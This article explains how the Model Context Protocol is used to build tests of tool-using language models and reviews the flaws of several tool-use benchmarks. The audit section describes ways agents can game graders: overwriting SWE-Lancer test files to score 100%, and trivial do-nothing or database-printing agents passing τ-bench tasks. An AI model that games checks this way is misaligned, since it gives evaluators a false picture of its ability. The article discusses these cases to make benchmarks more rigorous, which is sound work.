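# The Model Context Protocol as a Test Harness for Tool-Using Language Models

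## How the Model Context Protocol works and how a test is built on it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 to replace custom connectors. Before then, connecting five applications to ten services could require fifty separate connectors. Under MCP, the maker of a service writes one program, called an MCP server, that any application following the standard can use. Since 2025, researchers have also used the protocol to test language models. They connect a model to MCP servers for services such as maps or code repositories, give it a task and check the outcome.

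Rival companies took up the standard quickly. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the next month. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the directory for Anthropic's Claude models listed over 950 servers. This growth gives evaluators a large stock of working tools that were not written for a test.

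### Tool calls, hosts, clients and servers

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, an application gives it descriptions of tools along with the user's request. The model can then reply with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

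MCP divides this work among hosts, clients and servers, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and enforces permissions. An MCP server offers tools and can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. For each server, the host creates an MCP client that exchanges messages only with that server. Servers can also offer documents and prompt templates, but a test of tool use needs only the tools.

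The host keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the calls addressed to it and cannot see into other servers. In a test, the evaluator's software acts as the host, so it can record everything the model did across all the servers.

### One exchange, message by message

Clients and servers write their messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for structured requests and replies in which each reply repeats the number of the request it answers. Take an invented server that manages an office's meeting rooms. The client first requests the list of tools:

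```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

(These examples omit `_meta`, a block in every request that carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities.) The server has three tools, and its reply, cut here to the first of them, looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "find_rooms",
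      "description": "List free meeting rooms at a given time",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
          "hour": { "type": "integer" },
          "seats": { "type": "integer" }
        },
        "required": ["date", "hour"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
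  }
}
```

The tool schema consists of the name, description and typed parameters. The model has little other information about the tool before its first call, so a vague description can cause it to fail a task. In this schema, the date must be text, the hour must be a whole number, and the number of seats is optional.

The host now puts the tool descriptions into the model's input. Suppose the user wants a room for eight people at ten in the morning on 14 December 2026. The model picks `find_rooms` and fills in the values, and the client sends:

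```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_rooms",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-14", "hour": 10, "seats": 8 }
  }
}
```

The server looks up its bookings and returns:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Free: Elm (8 seats, 40 euros), Oak (12 seats, 65 euros)"
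    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model takes its next step. The model writes its tool calls in the format the host has set, and the host translates them into protocol messages.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page distinguishes two kinds of error in tool calls. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error occurs when the tool cannot complete a call, such as when a date is in the past or the service behind the tool is down. The server returns it as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message that can help the model correct its call. Clients should pass execution errors to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional. Two test harnesses can therefore both follow the specification even though only one shows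 the model an error when it misspells a tool's name.

### The revision of July 2026

The messages above follow the protocol's fifth specification, dated 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client opened with a handshake called `initialize`, and a server reached over the web answered with a session number that the client attached to every later request. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page lists the removal of both. Each request is now self-contained, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) page states that a server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. To learn a server's versions and capabilities in advance, a client can send a `server/discover` request.

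Many services still have to remember things between calls. A server now does this by returning an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Suppose the room server's second tool, `hold_room`, reserves a room for a few minutes and returns a `hold_id`, and its third tool, `confirm_booking`, requires that `hold_id`. In the release announcement, the maintainers wrote that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool, but they gave no measurements (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change moves some bookkeeping from the software to the model. In a test, a model that garbles the `hold_id` after a long run of other results now fails at a step that a session could have handled without the model's involvement.

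Every tool list now also carries `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat it as fresh (five minutes in the example above). Servers should return their tools in the same order each time, which removes one accidental difference between runs. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, the official Python client caches tool lists by default and answers repeated requests from the cache. An evaluator who changes the tools between two tasks but keeps the same client running may therefore show the model an outdated list.

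A server also may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next, although it may vary the list according to the caller's credentials. To hide a tool for a single task, an evaluator has to filter the list in the host, use credentials with narrower permissions or run a separately configured server.

A server can also pause a call to request something from the user, such as a confirmation. It returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. An unattended test has no user, so the evaluator must script the answers or decline the requests. The Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate in May spelled this value `inputRequired`. Clients must treat any unrecognised value as invalid, so harness code copied from that announcement would reject a legitimate reply. A later Model Context Protocol post says the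 maintainers now plan a new specification every six months, so the protocol version should be reported next to a score.

### From an exchange to a test

The software that turns such exchanges into a test is the evaluation harness. It does the host's work and adds a controlled start and a score at the end. Building a test on it takes seven steps:

1. Choose the servers. A live server connects to a working outside service whose data can change. A sandboxed server runs in an isolated environment that the evaluator can reset.
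2. Set the starting state. For the room server this means loading a database of rooms and existing bookings. On a live service the evaluator usually controls one account and has to take the rest of the data as it comes.
3. Expose the tools. The harness requests each server's list and decides what the model gets to see. It can include distractor tools, plausible ones that the task does not need.
4. Give the task, inside a scaffold: the prompts, loop and memory handling that make a model act as an agent.
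5. Cap the run, by number of calls, time or cost, so that a stuck model cannot go on forever.
6. Record the trajectory, the full sequence of messages, calls and results.
7. Score the run. A verifier, which is a script, can check the answer or the state the model left behind. Alternatively a second language model can grade the work as an LLM judge.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce built a harness of this kind for *MCP-Universe*, a benchmark of 231 tasks on 11 servers. For each task, the harness assembles a model and a scaffold, connects the servers and loads the matching checks. The main scaffold is ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result before thinking again. The prompt contains the tool descriptions as plain text, the history so far and a maximum number of steps. The model must reply in JSON with fields for the server, the tool and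 the arguments. This format is part of the harness rather than MCP, but a model can still fail by not following it. One of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, followed the prompt so poorly that Luo and colleagues ran it on a different scaffold, the OpenAI Agent SDK.

The verifiers also work through the protocol. In one task type, the model must create a code repository with certain branches on GitHub. After the model finishes, the harness calls the GitHub server's `list_branches` tool and compares the returned branch names with the required ones. The check does not use the model's own account of its work. For an investment question, another script recalculates the profit from market data and accepts an answer within 0.5 of it.

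If the GitHub server returns an error during the branch check, the published code treats them as missing and fails the model, even if the branches exist. Evaluators can avoid this by discarding and repeating such runs, provided that their code distinguishes a missing branch from a server error.

### A task in notation

Luo and colleagues also write the set-up down formally. Let $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_k\}$ be the servers, and let server $s_i$ offer the set of tools $T_i$. A task is then a triple

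$$\tau = (G, C, T_{\text{available}}), \qquad T_{\text{available}} = \bigcup_{i \in I} T_i$$

where $G$ is the goal, $C$ is the initial context with any background information, and $I$ picks out the servers available for this task. With $M$ as the set of models, $A$ as the set of agent architectures (scaffolds) and $\mathcal{T}$ as the set of tasks, the evaluation function is

$$E : M \times A \times \mathcal{T} \to \{0, 1\}$$

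It gives 1 if model $m$ in scaffold $a$ completes task $\tau$ by the benchmark's criteria, and 0 if not. The average over all tasks is the pass rate:

$$\text{pass rate}(m, a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} E(m, a, \tau)$$

The meeting-room example fits this scheme as follows. Server $s_1$ is the room server, with $T_1$ = {`find_rooms`, `hold_room`, `confirm_booking`}. Server $s_2$ is a weather service with $T_2$ = {`get_forecast`}. The evaluator connects both, so $I = \{1, 2\}$ and the model sees four tools, one of them a distractor. The goal $G$ is a confirmed booking of the cheapest free room with at least eight seats at 10:00 on 14 December, with all other bookings left as they were. The context $C$ includes the user's request and the contents of the database:

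| Room | Seats | Price | At 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | 20 euros | free |
| Yew | 10 | 30 euros | taken |
| Elm | 8 | 40 euros | free |
| Oak | 12 | 65 euros | free |

A successful run takes four steps. The model finds the free rooms, holds Elm, confirms with the `hold_id` it received and tells the user. The verifier then reads the database, finds one new booking for Elm and returns 1. If the model instead stops after the hold and tells the user that Elm is booked, its closing message may match the first run's word for word, but $E = 0$ because the database contains no confirmed booking. In a third run, the model checks the weather and holds Oak, then holds and confirms Elm instead. This run scores 1, because the verifier checks only the final state of the database. A benchmark that compared the model's calls with a script written in advance would probably fail it.

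The two-valued score gives no partial credit. A model that books Oak, which is available and big enough but too expensive, gets the same 0 as one that does nothing. Luo and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the average share of checks that a model passes per task.

The notation also leaves out two sources of variation. As a function, $E$ returns the same value every time for the same model, scaffold and task. But Luo and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1.0, where output varies from run to run, so the same combination can score 1 on one run and 0 on another. A test therefore estimates a probability of success, and a single run provides only one sample. The notation also has no symbol for the server's data. This does little harm in a sandbox, where the evaluator can restore the same database each time. On a live server, the data can change between runs, which changes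 the task without changing anything in the formula.

### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves open

Because every server lists its tools and accepts calls in the same way, an evaluator can replace one model or server without writing new connecting code. The protocol also specifies how messages travel, either through a local program's standard input and output or over HTTP, the web's ordinary transport. By design, MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs", according to the official Model Context Protocol architecture guide. How hard a test is depends mostly on the choices the protocol leaves open.

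| Part of the test | The protocol fixes | The evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | The `tools/list` request and the form of a tool schema | Which servers to connect, which tools to show, all at once or through a search |
| Calling tools | The `tools/call` request and typed arguments | System prompt, reply format, number of steps |
| Failures | Two kinds of error | Whether the model sees protocol errors, whether the harness retries |
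| State | No protocol sessions; explicit identifiers for anything that spans calls | Starting data, resets between runs |
| Outcome | The form of a tool's result | Verifier or judge, part credit, number of runs |

Some of these choices are easy to miss. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the client should keep them apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. The specification advises against using the server's self-reported name, because two servers may share one. Harness developers choose the identifier, so the model may see different tool names in different harnesses. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A benchmark that runs hundreds of tasks unattended lacks this safeguard, which a real deployment might have.

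Luo and colleagues measured the effects of two of these choices. Moving OpenAI's o3 from ReAct to the OpenAI Agent SDK raised its success rate from 26.4% to 31.6% on the same tasks, whereas Claude 4.0 Sonnet did slightly worse in the commercial Cursor agent than in ReAct. When they connected unrelated servers, for a total of 94 tools, Claude 4.0 Sonnet's success rate on map tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. That is a difference of only five tasks out of 45, so chance may explain part of it.

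## Fixed tool-use benchmarks and their limits

Before MCP, researchers tested tool use mostly with fixed benchmarks, in which the tasks, tool definitions and expected answers or calls are written in advance. These benchmarks differ mainly in what happens when the model calls a tool. In the simplest ones, a script compares the call with an expected one, so no tool has to run. Others send the call to a real web service, return a stored or simulated response, or run the call in a small simulated environment and then check its state.

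### Comparing a call with an expected call

API-Bank (2023) was an early test of this kind, with 73 tools and a set of dialogues in which annotators had marked the correct calls. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2024, became the standard one. A basic item consists of a user's request, one or more function definitions and an answer key. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes a scoring method based on the abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured breakdown of a piece of code. A script parses the model's call into a tree and compares the function name and arguments with the key. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the check allows differences in argument order and formatting but is strict about types. Since no function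 has to run, the method extends easily to thousands of functions.

It can also reject a correct call. UK AISI's *BFCL*, a page by Britain's AI Security Institute, reproduces an item about a function that takes a number of trials `n`, a number of successes `k` and a probability of success `p`. The expected call is:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

Suppose a model counts the failures instead. Five successes in 20 trials leave 15 failures, each with probability 0.4, so the model calls the function with `k=15` and `p=0.4`. The result is the same:

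$$\binom{20}{5}(0.6)^5(0.4)^{15} = \binom{20}{15}(0.4)^{15}(0.6)^5 \approx 0.0013$$

Comparing the calls marks this model wrong, because two of the three arguments differ from the key. Adding alternatives to the key does not help much. BFCL's keys can list several acceptable values for each argument, but a key that accepted 5 or 15 for `k` and 0.6 or 0.4 for `p` would also accept `k=5` with `p=0.4`, which gives about 0.075. Running both calls and comparing the results, allowing for rounding, works better, and BFCL's record for this item specifies such a comparison. The early leaderboard used both methods.

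In May 2024, *Granite Code Models* (2024) reported overall BFCL scores from 25.65% for IBM's 3-billion-parameter model to 57.12% for its 34-billion-parameter one. A year later, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, decisions in changing situations and long chains of steps. The leaderboard now tests more of these skills. Version 3 added conversations of several turns and, as *MAVEN* (2026) notes, keeps track of state. Version 4 added agent tasks such as web search. G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's code, dates that version to July 2025.

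Call matching is still used elsewhere. *UniToolCall* (2026) tries an exact match first, then falls back on ROUGE-L, which measures how much text two strings share in the same order. The fallback helps when two phrasings of a search query mean the same thing, but not in the binomial example, where a wrong call with `k=6` looks more like the key than the correct call with `k=15`.

### Real web services and their replacements

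ToolBench, also from 2023, took the opposite approach. It collected more than 16,000 public web APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's service, and let models call them. Since nobody could write down in advance what thousands of changing services would return, a language model judged the results. ToolBench was only partly fixed, because the tasks and tool descriptions stayed the same but the services behind them could change or disappear. A model could then score lower than it had a month earlier without having become worse.

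StableToolBench (2024) put a virtual server between the model and those services. The server returns a stored response if it has one. If it has none and the real service does not answer, a language model writes a plausible response from the tool's documentation. This made runs much more repeatable, but a simulated response can be wrong in ways the real service would not be. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark still needs a large model as judge, which makes it expensive to run at scale.

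### Checking the final state of a simulated world

τ-bench dates from June 2024, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of its latest version by the company behind it. A second language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, with instructions such as moving a flight to another city or, if that is impossible, cancelling and rebooking. The tested model has a rulebook, a database and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end a verifier compares the database with the correct final state and, for some tasks, checks that the model's replies contained a required piece of text.

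τ-bench also measures consistency. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from them all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. A model that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. In 2024 GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

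AppWorld, from the same year, applies the idea to a simulated phone user's life, with nine apps, 457 APIs and 750 tasks. The model writes code that calls the apps, and the verifier checks that the required changes happened and that nothing else changed. At the time, GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder set.

A state check accepts any sequence of actions that reaches a right outcome, but the task's author still has to list every right outcome. Cuadron and colleagues found a τ-bench booking task whose answer key accepted only zero checked bags, although the rules entitled the passenger to three free ones, so a model that added the three bags failed.

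### The audit by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined 17 widely used benchmarks for agents, turned the lessons into a checklist and applied it to ten of them. They set two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test.
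- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, fails the first condition because an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without writing any of the requested software. SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, fails the second because its tests miss some cases and so accept some faulty fixes. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

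In some τ-bench tasks, the user requests something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. They cite 35% on the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. A second trivial agent, which printed the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks only required the reply to contain a certain string.

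These agents behave the same way every time, so their pass^k is the same for every $k$, whereas an ordinary agent's falls as $k$ rises. Doing nothing therefore compares better as the demand for consistency gets stricter. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists 13 agents for the original 50 airline tasks, and four of them score below 38%.

Zhu and colleagues classify this fault as a task validity problem in their introduction and as an outcome validity problem in their detailed assessment. Both classifications are defensible. If the task is only to leave the database unchanged, the grader is right and the task is too easy. If the agent must look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse, the task is sound but the grader checks too little. Either way, running a do-nothing agent before release would have exposed the problem, and nine of the ten benchmarks reported no results from a trivial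 agent.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The checklist also gave τ-bench credit for manually verified answers. Five months later, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked each task and found many wrong answer keys. In one retail task, the expected action exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the key required issuing a $150 certificate to a passenger who was not entitled to it. They estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were too vague. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

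They corrected the tasks and retested three models, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place on the original airline tasks to first on the corrected version, so anyone who had used the original to choose a model for that kind of work would have chosen wrongly. The corrected version has both better grading and clearer instructions, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

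Princeton HAL removed 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. The best accuracy on the remaining 26 is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50. Some of the removed tasks may also have been harder than average, and each remaining task is worth almost four points. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, kept 27 airline and 71 retail tasks. It dropped the rest, including tasks whose expected actions leave the database unchanged, partly for quality and partly to suit its own experiment.

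Sierra has since adopted corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. The third version, τ³-bench, came out on 18 March 2026, according to its co-author Barres. It included more than 75 task fixes, according to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. By spring 2026, the best text models with reasoning solved about 85% of the tasks that Sierra used to compare text and voice agents. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the second version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well.

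### What the tests leave out

Even with perfect grading, these tests would not resemble ordinary work. In BFCL's basic items and τ-bench's older domains, the model receives its tool definitions at the start, so it never has to find out which tools exist. In Sierra's newest domain, a simulated bank, the agent must search 698 documents. Many of its tools appear only in those documents, and UK AISI explains that the agent must find and unlock such a tool before first calling it. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when the evaluators gave it exactly the documents it needed. Having to find information therefore lowered its score by about 15 percentage points, but most of the failures had other causes, such as misreading a policy or carrying out the steps wrongly.

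Fixed tests also tend to offer few distractor tools. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, criticise τ-bench for its small toolset and ToolBench for having largely unrelated tools. In their own MCP-based sandbox, with over 300 tools, the best model solved 55.31% of tasks, while experienced human volunteers solved 93.61%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tools, since many of these tools also depend on each other and sometimes fail at random. Luo and colleagues saw performance on map tasks fall after they added unrelated servers, which is more direct evidence, though it comes from few tasks.

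Errors are also usually predictable. A τ-bench tool may refuse a booking because of a wrong argument, but it does not time out, or fail on the first attempt and work on the second. ToolBench had many such failures, but nobody could reproduce them, and StableToolBench removed most of them. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Princeton HAL also scores agents on how well they handle faults in the clean τ-bench tasks, and 12 of its 13 agents score at least 0.95 out of 1. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often gave up politely after an access token error when it could have recovered. Agents may handle brief faults well but struggle when a fault requires a different plan.

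The effect of leaked tasks is harder to measure. Most of these benchmarks publish their tasks and answers, so the text can end up in a model's training data. A model could answer a single-turn BFCL item just by repeating the leaked answer. On τ-bench it would still have to carry out the calls, but the database starts out the same every time, so a memorised sequence would work. Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten benchmarks they examined, including τ-bench, described no measures against contamination. This means models could have learned the answers, but it doesn't show that any particular model did, and you can't tell from an old score.

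### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests take little compute to run. A single-turn BFCL item needs one reply from the model, while an average ComplexMCP task takes 11 rounds of tool calls. The ComplexMCP harness also sends about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of tool descriptions with every model call, which adds up to about 360,000 tokens per task. A developer who wants to test every intermediate version of a model can therefore run fixed tests far more often.

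Fixed benchmarks are repeatable and can isolate a single skill. BFCL has separate categories for one available function, several available functions, parallel calls and requests that no available function fits. If a model does well in the first category and badly in the second, its problem is probably choosing between functions. A failure on a live service is harder to diagnose because it could come from the choice of tool, the arguments, the service or a change in the data.

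Cuadron and colleagues used this property to find out which mistakes matter. They collected hundreds of τ-bench runs per model, counted each run's departures from a successful reference run, and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each departure changes the odds of success. On the airline tasks, one extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while one extra or missing lookup cut them by 4% to 19%. Part of this difference follows from the scoring, since the verifier mainly inspects the database, which lookups do not change. The analysis needed many runs of the same tasks from the same starting point, which a changing service cannot provide.

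### Which faults come from being fixed

Building fixed tasks better would remove many of the faults above. Wrong keys, vague instructions and credit for doing nothing are construction errors, and later versions of τ-bench have corrected many of them. Short tool lists and clean errors are design choices that a fixed test can avoid. Sierra's bank includes tool discovery in a fixed test, and ComplexMCP generates its random failures from a seed, a number that makes the same failures recur in each run.

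Other problems do result from keeping a benchmark fixed. Once published, its tasks can leak into training data. A test of fixed difficulty eventually stops separating the best models. Tool definitions written in 2024 become outdated as the services they describe change. New or private tasks can slow the first two problems, and the third requires regular updates, but each remedy gives up some of the comparability that made the test useful.

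Freezing a benchmark also keeps outside changes from breaking its tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, relies partly on public websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. In their checklist, they therefore recommend freezing the whole environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing.

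Moving a test to MCP does not solve these problems. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to BFCL's narrow scoring and let an LLM judge accept any route to a correct answer. But they wrote the 600 queries and their reference answers in advance, and they kept only 33 of 369 candidate servers, excluding those that store state between queries because resetting them was too difficult. When an answer depends on the date, the reference answer is the one that was correct when the annotators recorded it, so a model that correctly reports the current value from a working tool may differ from the reference answer.

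## Tests against live servers

Outdated reference answers are a bigger problem on live servers. Flight prices, issue counts and search results can change between the day someone writes a task and the day a model attempts it, so the evaluator needs another way to determine the right answer.

Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 handle this differently. The sizes of MCP-Bench and MCPEval in the table come from a comparison in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

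| Benchmark | Tasks | Servers | Tools | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 | 133 | Scripts, some of which look up the current answer |
| LiveMCP-101 | 101 | 41 | 260 | An LLM judge compares the run with a reference run made at the same time |
| MCP-Bench | 104 | 28 | 250 | Rule checks and an LLM judge |
| MCPEval | 676 | 5 | 19 | An LLM judge, on automatically generated tasks |
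| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 36 | 220 | An LLM judge checks the answer against a list of stored facts |

### Looking up the answer at test time

MCP-Universe has 84 different checking scripts. Four are format evaluators, which check only that the model's answer has the required form. Another 32 are static evaluators, which compare the answer with one that Luo and colleagues collected by hand. This method works for facts that no longer change, such as a past share price. The remaining 48 are dynamic evaluators, which get the correct answer from a live service at test time.

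One task names two GitHub repositories and asks the model to fork (copy into the user's account) the one with fewer open issues. The model must then add a link to the other repository at the bottom of the fork's README file. Nobody can write down the right choice in advance, because people keep opening and closing issues. A grading script therefore has to count the issues, work out which fork should exist, and check the account for that fork and its link.

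This means the script reads the data some time after the model does. For the issue counts, the delay matters only if the two repositories have nearly the same number of issues. It matters more in a task that asks for the cheapest direct economy fare from Singapore to Beijing five days ahead, because an airline can change a fare at any time. The lookup can also reject a valid answer. To verify a place the model recommended, one published script searches Google Maps for the place's name and looks for its identifier among the results. If the identifier is missing, the model fails, even if the place exists and suits the request.

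Luo and colleagues do not report how often such errors happened, but nothing in their results suggests the errors were common. Nine of the 15 models passed a larger share of the dynamic checks than of the static ones, and the other six passed a smaller share. This is only rough evidence because the two types of check cover different questions.

In August 2025, GPT-5 had the highest success rate at 43.72%, followed by Grok-4 at 33.33% and Claude 4.0 Sonnet at 29.44%. GPT-5 solved 67.5% of the finance tasks but only 30.3% of the repository tasks. The conference abstract by Luo and colleagues lists GPT-5 at 44.16%, a difference of one task.

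Two design choices pushed these scores down. Luo and colleagues replaced any task that models could easily do without the servers, or could solve consistently with them within five tries, so the remaining tasks are harder than a random selection of similar requests. A model could also fail a task solely because of its answer's format. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed almost half of the format checks, and o3 sometimes just copied the format instructions from the prompt.

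In June 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats listed only one score for Luo and colleagues' benchmark, 45.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Much stronger models have come out since the 2025 results, which are best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

Luo and colleagues rejected LLM judges partly because a judge's knowledge is static and so cannot include today's prices. This objection is good against a judge that relies only on its training, but much weaker if the evaluator gives the judge an up-to-date answer to compare with.

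### Running a reference plan alongside the model

Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, get that fresh answer from a second agent that does the same task at the same time. Their method has five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 writes a request based on the descriptions of the available tools. People and models revise it until the tools can solve it and someone can verify the result.
2. o3 drafts a plan, which consists of a sequence of tool calls with their arguments and some Python code to extract the needed facts from the results.
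3. The researchers correct the plan and check it by hand over at least three runs. Revising all the plans took about 120 hours of expert time.
4. At test time, two agents start together. The reference agent, GPT-4.1, follows the plan. The tested model gets only the request, 15 servers with a total of 76 to 125 tools, and a limit of 30 rounds.
5. GPT-4.1, now acting as the judge, compares the two results and scores the tested model from 1 to 5.

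In one hard task, a father wants to take his son to a basketball game exactly 60 days from today. The son has hinted that his favourite team's name "owes a huge debt to a Spielberg sci-fi masterpiece". The father needs a list of Airbnb flats that cost $150 to $160 for the night before the game and are within a 12-minute walk of the arena. The plan already contains the fixed parts of the answer, which are the team (the Toronto Raptors) and the coordinates of its arena. The reference agent works out the changing parts during the test. It gets today's date, calculates the dates 59 and 60 days later, searches Airbnb, calculates the walking distances and keeps the flats within one kilometre.

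If $s_i$ is the judge's score for the result of task $i$ and $N$ is the number of tasks, the two main measures are

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = 5], \qquad \text{average result score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i - 1}{4}$$

Only a 5 counts as a success, but a 4 counts as 0.75 in the average result score. GPT-5 had a success rate of 58.42% and an average result score of 73.02%. It solved 26 of the 30 easy tasks but only 16 of the 41 hard ones. OpenAI's o3 came second with a success rate of 46.53%. The judge also scores each model's trajectory, but that score does not affect the success rate.

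GPT-4.1 is the reference agent, the judge and one of the tested models, with a success rate of 35.64%. This could bias the scores in its favour. To check the judge, Yin and colleagues asked human experts to grade 30 tasks for each of six models. The experts' agreement with the judge on the results was above 0.85 for every model, on a version of Cohen's kappa where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores from two other judges, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also correlated closely with GPT-4.1's.

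A faulty plan is a bigger risk to these scores than a faulty judge. In one task, the user wants the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the published plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". A model that does what the user asked may find five different videos, and the judge would compare correct work with the wrong reference. Repeated runs might not expose this mistake, because the plan runs without errors every time.

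Some of the hard tasks also test more than tool use. In one, the user describes three shops in riddles and wants the nearest branch of each. The first is a chain that shares its name with a basketball arena. The right answer is Target, but one model chose the bank Chase and then searched the map for it with well-formed calls. Yin and colleagues class this as a semantic error, meaning valid arguments that do not fit the task, although the model's mistake was in solving the riddle. Semantic errors were the main cause of failure, affecting 16% to 25% of all tasks even for the best models.

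### Grading without a reference run

MCP-Bench combines rule checks with an LLM judge. The rules check what can be settled from the record of a run, such as whether a tool exists or whether the arguments fit its schema. The judge is more useful for broader questions, such as whether the model did what the user wanted. Neither needs a stored answer, so both still work when the data change. But a judge with no correct answer to compare against may miss a wrong figure in a well-written reply. Yin and colleagues criticise MCP-Bench for lacking verifiable answers. Bandi and colleagues add that a judge that rates a whole response may treat a long answer differently from an equally correct short one.

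MCPEval generates its tasks automatically, so it has 676 tasks for only 19 tools, about 36 per tool, compared with fewer than five per tool in MCP-Atlas. Bandi and colleagues warn that automatic generation can make tasks worse and less natural. The experience of Yin and colleagues supports this. Even with carefully tuned prompts, o3 wrote some requests that the tools could not solve and others whose results were hard to verify.

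But writing tasks by hand is slow. MCP-Atlas tasks took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work each, or about 4,600 hours for the whole set. A company that wants to test a model on its own internal server may realistically have to use generated tasks.

### Asking for facts that should not change

MCP-Atlas avoids the problem of changing answers by asking only for information that should stay the same. Each task is a single message that typically requires three to six tool calls, usually on more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the result of one call determines which call the model should make next.

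The prompts name no tools or servers. The model gets 10 to 25 tools and must use the request and the tool descriptions to choose the right ones. Between three and seven are necessary, and five to ten are distractors. Many distractors come from the same servers as the necessary tools, so picking the right server is not enough.

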